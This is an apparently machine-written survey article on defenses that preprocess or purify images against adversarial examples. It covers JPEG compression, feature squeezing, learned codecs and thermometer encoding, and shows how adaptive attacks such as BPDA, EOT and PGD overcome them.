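# Input transformation and purification defenses against adversarial examples, from JPEG compression to diffusion models

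## Adversarial examples and defenses that clean the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers have proposed many defenses over more than a decade. One family leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the picture first. The cleaning step may compress the picture, round its pixel values, resize or crop it at random, or pass it through a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. The newest versions use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. Attackers who took the cleaning step into account defeated most of the early designs, and researchers still disagree about how much protection the recent ones give.

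The best-known adversarial example is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. To a human eye the picture stayed the same. GoogLeNet had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and it labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The recipe fits on one line:

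$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether increasing or decreasing that value raises the loss. The attacker ignores the gradient's size and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

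Their explanation of why it works uses a linear model. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, the change shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, and $n is large for images, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The change to each value is too small to see, but all the changes move the output in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, which is why networks that tolerate noise can still fail against this attack.

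### Budgets and datasets

Any claim of robustness must specify how much the attacker may change the input. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance allowed between the original $x$ and the altered $x'$. Most papers use one of two distances. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is 8/255, or about 0.031. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} \le \epsilon$, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. On a picture with 3,072 values, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one value, or about 0.009 to every value. Researchers normalize the $\ell_2$ distance in different ways, so $\ell_2$ figures from different papers may not be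 comparable.

Neither budget describes real attackers very well, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They defend the budgets because using them makes claims precise enough to refute. They add that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. However, withstanding the small changes does not show that a model will withstand realistic ones.

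Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The most widely used version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The datasets differ greatly in difficulty. The standard undefended networks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had a clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, of 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on ImageNet. Typical $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white anyway.

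### Putting a preprocessor in front of the classifier

A defense that cleans the input runs it through a preprocessor $g$ before the classifier $f$, so the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor must change the image enough to remove the perturbation, but keep $g(x)$ close enough to $x$ that the classifier can still recognize what the image shows. When $g$ uses a generative model, the process is usually called purification.

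These defenses are practical because nobody has to retrain the classifier, which may be large or belong to someone else. *Defense-GAN* (2018), one of the early purification papers, presents its generative model as an add-on that works with any classifier and assumes nothing about the attack. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) made a similar case for what they called model-agnostic defenses. They argued that model-specific defenses rely on assumptions about the attacker, such as the distance it minimizes, which an attacker can simply violate. They also hoped that a transformation $g$ that was complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random would make it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient, even with full knowledge of $f$ and $g$. Much of the later research concerns whether such transformations have this effect.

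The main rival approach, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained the parameters $\theta$ on the worst perturbation $\delta$ that an attack could find within the allowed set $S$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training has held up far better than most alternatives, but it has three drawbacks. With an attack of $T$ steps, each training batch takes $T+1$ times as much computation, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on them, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Finally, the training targets one kind of perturbation budget and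 gives only limited protection against others. A preprocessor that worked would avoid all three drawbacks.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the perturbation budget permits and what the attacker knows. There are three common settings for the attacker's knowledge. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to query it. The attacker can train a substitute network and craft adversarial examples for it that may also fool the target, or can estimate gradients by changing one pixel value at a time and observing the output. Estimating gradients this way is slow. Mucsányi and colleagues count 120,001 queries for a single gradient on a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels.

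In the grey-box setting of Guo and colleagues, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights but is unaware of the defense. A white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the preprocessor. If the preprocessor is random, the white-box attacker knows the distribution of its random choices but not the particular draw in advance.

Grey-box results make defenses look good, but Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Secrecy about $g$ is a weak basis for a defense, even if white-box attacks are less realistic than black-box ones because companies rarely publish their models, as Mucsányi and colleagues argue. A white-box test also covers attackers who know less. White-box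 results under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defense, therefore matter most for a preprocessor.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under attack. True robustness requires the correct label at every point inside the perturbation budget, and nobody can check every point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attack only searches that space, so when it finds no adversarial example, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and it depends on the attack as well as the model. For example, at a budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under the same attack with 20 steps.

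### PGD and AutoAttack

That multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the workhorse of the field. It starts at a random point inside the budget and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_B\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(g(x^t)), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $B$ is the set of images within the budget, and $\Pi_B$ moves a point that has strayed outside $B$ back to the nearest point in it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. For an $\ell_2$ budget the attacker steps along the gradient, scaled to unit length, in place of its sign.

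PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or loss. The standard cross-entropy loss depends on the probability that the classifier gives the correct class, and when this is almost exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that evaluators don't have to make these choices. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their own step size when progress slows. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between class scores, so scaling up the scores does not make its gradient vanish. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only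 if all four attacks fail. On one CIFAR-10 model, changing only the loss from cross-entropy to the ratio-based one lowered accuracy under attack from 79.7% to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defenses and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. In 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. For defenses with randomness at test time, they used a modified version in which the PGD attacks averaged 20 gradients at each step. They dropped FAB from this version because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make the classification correct again. Many purification defenses use random preprocessors, and the standard version may provide little evidence of their robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defenses.

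### How a preprocessor hides the gradient

All these gradient attacks need the derivative of the loss through the whole defended system. By the chain rule it has two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The right-hand factor comes from the ordinary classifier and usually causes no trouble. The left-hand factor, the Jacobian $J_g$, describes how each output value of the preprocessor changes with each input value, and it can make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defense's design leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, although adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish three kinds.

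Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because $g$ contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding. If $g$ rounds pixel values to eight levels, a tiny change in the input almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in. JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and other discrete encodings of pixel values have this effect.

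The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessor forwards and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in only when computing the gradient. Since a good preprocessor keeps $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

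BPDA cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real $g$. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or useless. The identity is a fair substitute because $g(x) \approx x$, the same property that keeps clean accuracy high. BPDA is still an approximation, so when it fails to break a defense, the cause may be a poor substitute.

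Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, as in preprocessors that resize, crop or drop pixels at random. The attacker can compute a gradient for one draw, but the defense will use another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging over $n$ independent draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

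*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make physical adversarial objects that survive changes of camera angle and lighting, by optimizing over many simulated views at once. Its 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only two. A random preprocessor poses much the same problem as a moving camera. Averaging over $n$ random draws takes computation proportional to $n$, but the random error falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an evaluator with limited computing power will be tempted to use too few draws. If a preprocessor is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA.

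Preprocessors that run a long loop, feeding each round's output into the next, are prone to vanishing or exploding gradients. The Jacobian of the whole loop is a product of many Jacobians, and such a product easily shrinks towards zero or blows up. Purifiers that use a generative model to search for a matching image have this problem, and *Defense-GAN* lists the difficulty of getting gradients through its inner loop as an obstacle to white-box attacks. An attacker can apply BPDA here too, or can reparameterize by writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the preprocessor $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$ and never has to differentiate the loop.

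### Warning signs

Obfuscation can be accidental, and the designers of a defense may honestly take a failed attack for a robust model. The 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues lists five symptoms:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
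- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success, although an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always win.
- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Croce and Hein's results for a network with deliberately discontinuous activation functions show the second symptom. The network's accuracy was at least 32% under each of the three gradient-based attacks but only 20.4% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

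A defense can pass all five checks even when its measured robustness comes from gradient obfuscation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a method that injects random noise into a network's layers and shows none of the symptoms. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack used EOT over 25 draws, accuracy dropped to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. So although the symptoms are good evidence of a problem, a defense's lack of them is weak evidence that it is robust.

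Athalye and colleagues also measured how common obfuscated gradients were among nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model stated in each defense's paper. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training.

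Adaptive attacks soon became standard in papers on new defenses. Even so, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent thirteen more defenses, nearly all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own designers. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without considering what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that tailoring an attack to a defense cannot be automated.

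## JPEG compression and reduced colour depth

The preprocessors that need the least computation are standard image tools. JPEG compression discards fine detail from a photograph, and bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Both involve rounding, which shatters gradients. Nearly all the promising early results came from tests using attacks that ignored the compression.

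### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values, using a fixed linear formula. It then averages the colour values over squares of two by two pixels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour. Next it cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block $B$ as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The weight of each pattern is

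$$C_{u,v} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\alpha(u)\,\alpha(v)\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} B_{x,y}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

with $\alpha(0)=1/\sqrt{2}$ and $\alpha=1$ otherwise. $C_{0,0}$ is the weight of a completely flat pattern, and $C_{7,7}$ is the weight of the finest one.

The DCT itself loses nothing. Most of the loss comes from quantization, where the encoder divides each weight by an entry in a fixed table $Q$ and rounds the result to the nearest integer:

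$$D_{u,v} = \mathrm{round}\big(C_{u,v}/Q_{u,v}\big)$$

To display the picture, a decoder multiplies $D$ by $Q$ and reverses the other steps. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) gives the usual table for brightness. At quality 50, the divisor is 16 for the flat pattern's weight and 99 for the finest pattern's, so a weight below 49.5 for the finest pattern rounds to zero. Every divisor doubles at quality 25 and halves at quality 75.

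Researchers expected quantization to erase adversarial perturbations, which often look like fine speckle. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) likened its effect to selective blurring. The expectation is plausible because photographs contain little of the finest patterns, so the weights for those patterns start near zero. If a perturbation moves every pixel in a block up or down by 8 levels at random, each of the 64 weights changes by roughly 8, and the weights for the finest patterns still round to zero.

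However, JPEG removes only perturbations of a certain shape, and an attacker who knows about the compression can avoid that shape. Raising all 64 pixels by 8 levels uses the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, but puts the whole change into the flat pattern, whose weight rises by 64. That is four times the pattern's divisor at quality 50, so the change survives in full.

### Early tests with unaware attackers

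Most image datasets consist of JPEG files, so the natural photographs in them belong to the set of images that JPEG can produce. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) hypothesised that an adversarial perturbation would probably push an image out of this set, and that compressing the image again might bring it back.

Dziugaite and colleagues used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy of 58%, and compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75. A perturbation of 1/255 cut accuracy to 23%, and JPEG restored it to 48%. At 5/255, JPEG raised accuracy only from 11% to 26%, and at 10/255 from 9% to 17%. As a control, they took the change JPEG had made to each image attacked at 1/255, shuffled its values among the pixels, and added the shuffled version to the attacked image instead. Accuracy fell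 to 7%, so JPEG's benefit did not come simply from adding noise of the same size. They still called JPEG "far from a solution" and warned that it could not guard against adversarial examples by itself. Their one-step attack, computed on the network without JPEG, was about the easiest attack a defense could face.

Das and colleagues added retraining, which they called vaccination. They trained nine versions of a classifier on images compressed at qualities from 100 down to 20, then had each version vote on nine compressed copies of the input, for a total of 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, and from 27.4% to 82.7% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Clean accuracy stayed at about 83%. Gains were smaller on German traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 73.4% under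 FGSM at 0.08. Again, the attacks targeted the original network. Das and colleagues suggested that the defender could switch to another combination of qualities if an attacker learned about the ensemble. This relies on keeping the new combination secret, which helps only if one adversarial image cannot work across many qualities.

Their next design made the compression random. In *SHIELD* (2018), Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues compressed every 8 by 8 block at a quality drawn from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and passed the result to four networks, each retrained on images of one of those qualities. They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

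| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Iterative FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

SHIELD scores very well against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, but JPEG at quality 100, which hardly changes a picture, scores even higher. Both attacks search for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, so their adversarial images lie just across the decision boundary, and a slight disturbance is enough to move them back. The two FGSM columns are more informative, and in them SHIELD beats JPEG at each individual quality setting. SHIELD is also fast, processing all 50,000 images in about 150 seconds.

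None of these attacks took the compression into account. Das and colleagues discussed BPDA as a possible way around JPEG and were unsure whether Shin and Song's method would work against random blocks, but they tested neither. In principle, the randomness does not prevent an attack. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks, which allow far too many combinations of quality levels to try them all, but an attacker using EOT needs only a sample.

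A related format, JPEG2000, replaces the block-by-block DCT with wavelets, so it leaves no visible block edges. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) compared the two formats on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. At the strongest compression the study's tools allowed, JPEG2000 raised accuracy under FGSM at 5/255 from 22.1% to 63.4%, and JPEG raised it to 47.5%. But the JPEG2000 files were about half the size, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of compression. When both formats distorted the picture equally, neither was consistently better. This study, too, used only attacks computed on the classifier without the compression step.

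### Feature squeezing

Reducing colour depth is simpler than JPEG because it works on each value separately. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits,

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used colour-depth reduction together with smoothing filters, such as a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, reducing the depth to 4 bits raised average accuracy against eleven attacks from 2.3% to 44.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 93.1%.

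Xu and colleagues proposed using the squeezers to detect adversarial examples, and did not recommend either one as a defense by itself. They pointed out that an attacker facing 1-bit colour could submit a picture made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person but rounds to any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Their detector runs the classifier on the original and the squeezed copies, and rejects the input if the predicted probabilities differ by more than a threshold, set so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed it. The best combinations caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The rate varied a lot by attack and was only 21% against FGSM on CIFAR-10. None of the eleven attacks took the squeezing into account.

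### Why rounding leaves the attacker a way through

The grey picture is an extreme case of an effect found in every rounded image. If a defender reduces 256 levels to 8, the allowed values are 255/7, or about 36.4, apart. A pixel's rounded value changes when its original value crosses the midpoint between two allowed values. For example, the midpoint between the allowed values 73 and 109 is about 91.

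Now let an attacker raise every pixel by 8 levels. A pixel at 100 moves to 108, and both round to 109, so the change vanishes. A pixel at 88 moves to 96, and its rounded value jumps from 73 to 109. If pixel values are spread uniformly, the share that crosses a midpoint is 8/36.4, or about 22%, and the other 78% do not change at all after rounding. The average change is

$$0.22 \times 36.4 + 0.78 \times 0 \approx 8$$

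which is exactly what the attacker put in. Rounding gathers the perturbation into fewer, larger jumps without shrinking it on average. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the success of an attack depends mostly on that average.

An attacker who knows where the midpoints lie can do better still by leaving alone the pixels that are too far from a midpoint to cross it. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, this leaves more of the budget for larger changes to other pixels. Changing a pixel close to a midpoint by one or two levels can shift its quantized value by 36.

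The attack still has to find the right direction despite the zero derivative, and BPDA does this by using the identity in place of rounding when it computes the gradient. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 86, the gradient points towards a higher value, and the step size is 2 levels. After two steps the pixel is at 90, but its rounded value is still 73. The third step takes it to 92, its rounded value jumps to 109, and the next gradient reflects the jump. With true derivatives, the pixel would have stayed at 86. The identity works as a substitute because its slope of 1 matches the average slope of the staircase, which rises 36 levels for every 36 levels of input. Thermometer encoding, a later discrete code for pixel values, has the same kind of staircase.

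MNIST is a partial exception because its images are already nearly black and white. Reducing them to 1-bit colour rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, and an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 cannot push a pixel value below 0.2 or above 0.8 across that threshold. For those pixels, rounding removes any perturbation within the budget.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke feature squeezing before BPDA was named. They ran an optimizer on the network without the rounding step, checked after each step whether the rounded picture fooled the classifier, and restarted many times from random points. This succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried at 3 bits, the same 8 levels as in the example. The average $\ell_2$ distortion was 0.945, compared with 0.214 for the undefended network. Spread evenly over a picture, these distortions would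 change each colour value by about 4 and 1 of the original 256 levels, respectively. Rounding therefore forced the attack to make larger changes, but they remained hard to see. On MNIST at 1 bit the attack also always succeeded, with a distortion of 3.86 against 1.38. The $\ell_2$ measure helped there because it permits large changes to single pixels. The median filter gave no protection on CIFAR-10, where the distortion was 0.205.

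He and colleagues also defeated the detector on every CIFAR-10 image, with an average distortion of 0.601. They optimized against the plain and smoothed copies together, and kept only pictures that also passed the check on the rounded copy. These adversarial pictures scored as less suspicious than the clean ones, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 against 0.225. A picture that passes the combined check will normally fool the classifier after rounding too, so the lower distortion suggests that the earlier figure of 0.945 overstated the distortion needed to defeat rounding alone.

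### Attacking through a differentiable JPEG

JPEG rounds DCT weights where feature squeezing rounds pixels, so the identity trick applies to it as well. Shin and Song built a closer substitute. Every step of JPEG except the rounding is already differentiable, and for the rounding they used

$$\mathrm{round}(x) + \big(x - \mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3$$

This approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Its slope is $3(x-\mathrm{round}(x))^2$, which is zero at whole numbers and 0.75 halfway between them. The gradient is therefore largest for the DCT coefficients nearest a rounding boundary, which a small change can cause to round to a different whole number.

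The test used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack was targeted, meaning it had to make the classifier output one particular wrong class out of 1,000. At a perturbation size of 7/255, ten steps of iterative FGSM using gradients from the network alone succeeded 99.2% of the time without a defense and 0.1% of the time against JPEG at quality 25. Taking gradients through a differentiable version of JPEG at that quality raised the success rate against the defense to 64.5%.

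But these pictures had overfitted to the one quality and fooled the undefended network only 1.3% of the time. Shin and Song therefore combined gradients from four versions of the model, with no compression and with qualities 75, 50 and 25, giving more weight to whichever version the attack was fooling least. The new pictures succeeded against these versions 97.2%, 90.5%, 84.2% and 69.1% of the time, respectively. One adversarial picture can work across a range of qualities, which undermines keeping the quality secret or changing it as a defense. The undirected attack, where any wrong label counts, is easier. At 3/255 and quality 50, accuracy was 30.4% when the attacker ignored JPEG and 0.6% when the attacker passed the gradient through it.

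*On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2021) later addressed the hypothesis of Dziugaite and colleagues that adversarial examples lie outside the set of JPEG images. It used gradients with respect to the DCT weights to decide which way to round each one, so that the finished adversarial example is itself a JPEG file. Recompressing such a file at the same settings removes little.

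### Learned compression

Guo and colleagues had already demoted JPEG and bit-depth reduction to baselines for their random transformations, but compression returned as a defense with neural codecs. In these, an encoder network turns the picture into a short code and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from it. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{D} - \beta\,\mathcal{R}$$

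where the rate is the number of bits, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between original and reconstruction, and $\mathcal{R}$ is realism, a measure of how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches that of natural images. With a high $\beta$, the decoder fills in plausible texture where the code has kept none, such as leaves on a tree.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked several such codecs on ImageNet. One attack ignored the codec. Another ran PGD with gradients through the codec, using a differentiable approximation for JPEG. Two used BPDA, one with the identity function standing in for the codec and the other with a surrogate network trained to imitate the codec's output. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 at 4/255. Hyperprior is a codec trained for low distortion, HiFiC is a related codec trained for realism, and CRDR has an adjustable realism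 setting.

| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | Gradient through codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. An evaluator who attacked it using only Hyperprior's own gradients would have reported 78.8% robust accuracy, but the surrogate attack reduced accuracy to 1.0%. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random noise, the attack performed about as badly as it had with the real gradients.

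The realistic codecs were more robust, but most of these attacks took only ten steps, and longer attacks reduced accuracy further. On 5,000 images at 4/255, high-realism CRDR had an accuracy of 36.1% after 10 steps of PGD, 23.3% after 50 and 19.2% after 400. After 400 steps, low-realism CRDR was at 7.7% and JPEG at 0.3%. Part of the gap between the two CRDR settings comes from clean accuracy, which is 62.0% at high realism and 46.1% at low realism. But the high-realism setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, about 31% compared with 17%, so realism seems to make these attacks harder.

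Räber and colleagues suggest two reasons. Realistic reconstructions contain fewer of the artifacts that confuse classifiers, and the invented texture may drown out what is left of the perturbation. The abstract also states that the effect is not due to gradient masking, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that raising the realism setting does not add to the masking. The loss surface around attacked images was about equally rough at both settings, with standard deviations of 0.33 at low realism and 0.32 at high realism. The standard deviation for the bare classifier was 0.05, so gradients are much harder to follow through either version of CRDR than through the classifier alone.

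Other results in the same study point to some remaining masking. Attacks on high-realism CRDR worked better with gradients from a lower realism setting than with the codec's own gradients, leaving 21.2% accuracy instead of 24.3% at 8/255, and 8.0% instead of 13.9% at 16/255. Räber and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking", which standard PGD does not fully overcome. They also argue that accuracy near zero at large budgets makes the robustness at small budgets more credible. That is a useful check, but a defense can pass it and still mask gradients, as Popovic and colleagues showed for noise injection. The 19.2% figure is best read as an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

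The study's test of repeated compression shows how large such an overestimate can be. Earlier work had reported that compressing a picture repeatedly strengthens the defense. Against a defense with 50 rounds of JPEG, PGD at 8/255 left 67.9% accuracy when the attacker took gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attacker took them through a single round.

Räber and colleagues also applied CRDR to the inputs of eleven leading ImageNet classifiers that were already robust. It lowered the accuracy of every classifier, both with and without an attack. The best classifier's accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 70.7% to 66.8%.

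## Thermometer encoding of pixel values

Reducing colour depth rounds a pixel value but still gives the network a single number. Thermometer encoding also rounds the value, then writes the result as a row of ones and zeros. Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) that this small change made networks much more robust on CIFAR-10, MNIST and two other image datasets, without hurting performance on clean images. Their best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 30% under a better attack.

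### The linearity hypothesis and the code

Thermometer encoding targets the linearity that Goodfellow, one of its designers, had earlier blamed for adversarial examples. In an ordinary first layer, a pixel value $x$ contributes $wx$, where $w$ is a weight, so raising $x$ by $\epsilon$ adds $w\epsilon$ regardless of $x$. The encoding is meant to break this proportionality at the input.

With $l$ levels, the code for $x$ is a row of $l$ bits:

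$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 but not the rest, so its code is 1111110000. The ones fill the row from the left, like the liquid in a thermometer. The network has a separate weight $w_k$ for each bit, and the pixel contributes $\sum_k w_k \tau(x)_k$. Training can make this sum rise, fall or stay level at each threshold, whereas $wx$ is always a straight line.

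The more familiar one-hot encoding sets only the bit for the level that contains the value, so 0.66 becomes 0000001000. This loses the order of the levels, since the code for 0.66 differs in two bits from the code for 0.74 and also from the code for 0.05. In thermometer encoding, the first pair differs in one bit and the second in six, so similar colours get similar codes. A perturbation of 0.031 is smaller than the gap of 0.1 between thresholds, so it can flip at most one of a value's ten bits. If pixel values are spread evenly, a perturbation of that size in a given direction flips no bits for about 69% of values.

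But each flip is a large jump, from 0 to 1. Counting the ones and dividing by $l$ gives a rounded version of the pixel value, so a thermometer code contains the same information as a picture with reduced colour depth. The average size of the perturbation stays the same, as with rounding, but the code also lets the network respond to each jump differently.

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 30,720 bits, so the defender has to train a network for the new input. JPEG compression, by contrast, can be placed in front of an existing classifier.

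### LS-PGA and the claimed robustness

Ordinary PGD cannot run on a thermometer-encoded network, because the bits have no useful derivative with respect to the pixel. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack for discrete codes, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel value, the attack keeps a score, or logit, for every level within the perturbation budget. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network receives the weighted average of the corresponding codes. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can compute a gradient and adjust the scores to raise the loss. Lowering the softmax temperature during the attack shifts nearly all the weight onto one level. At the end, the attack picks the level with the highest score.

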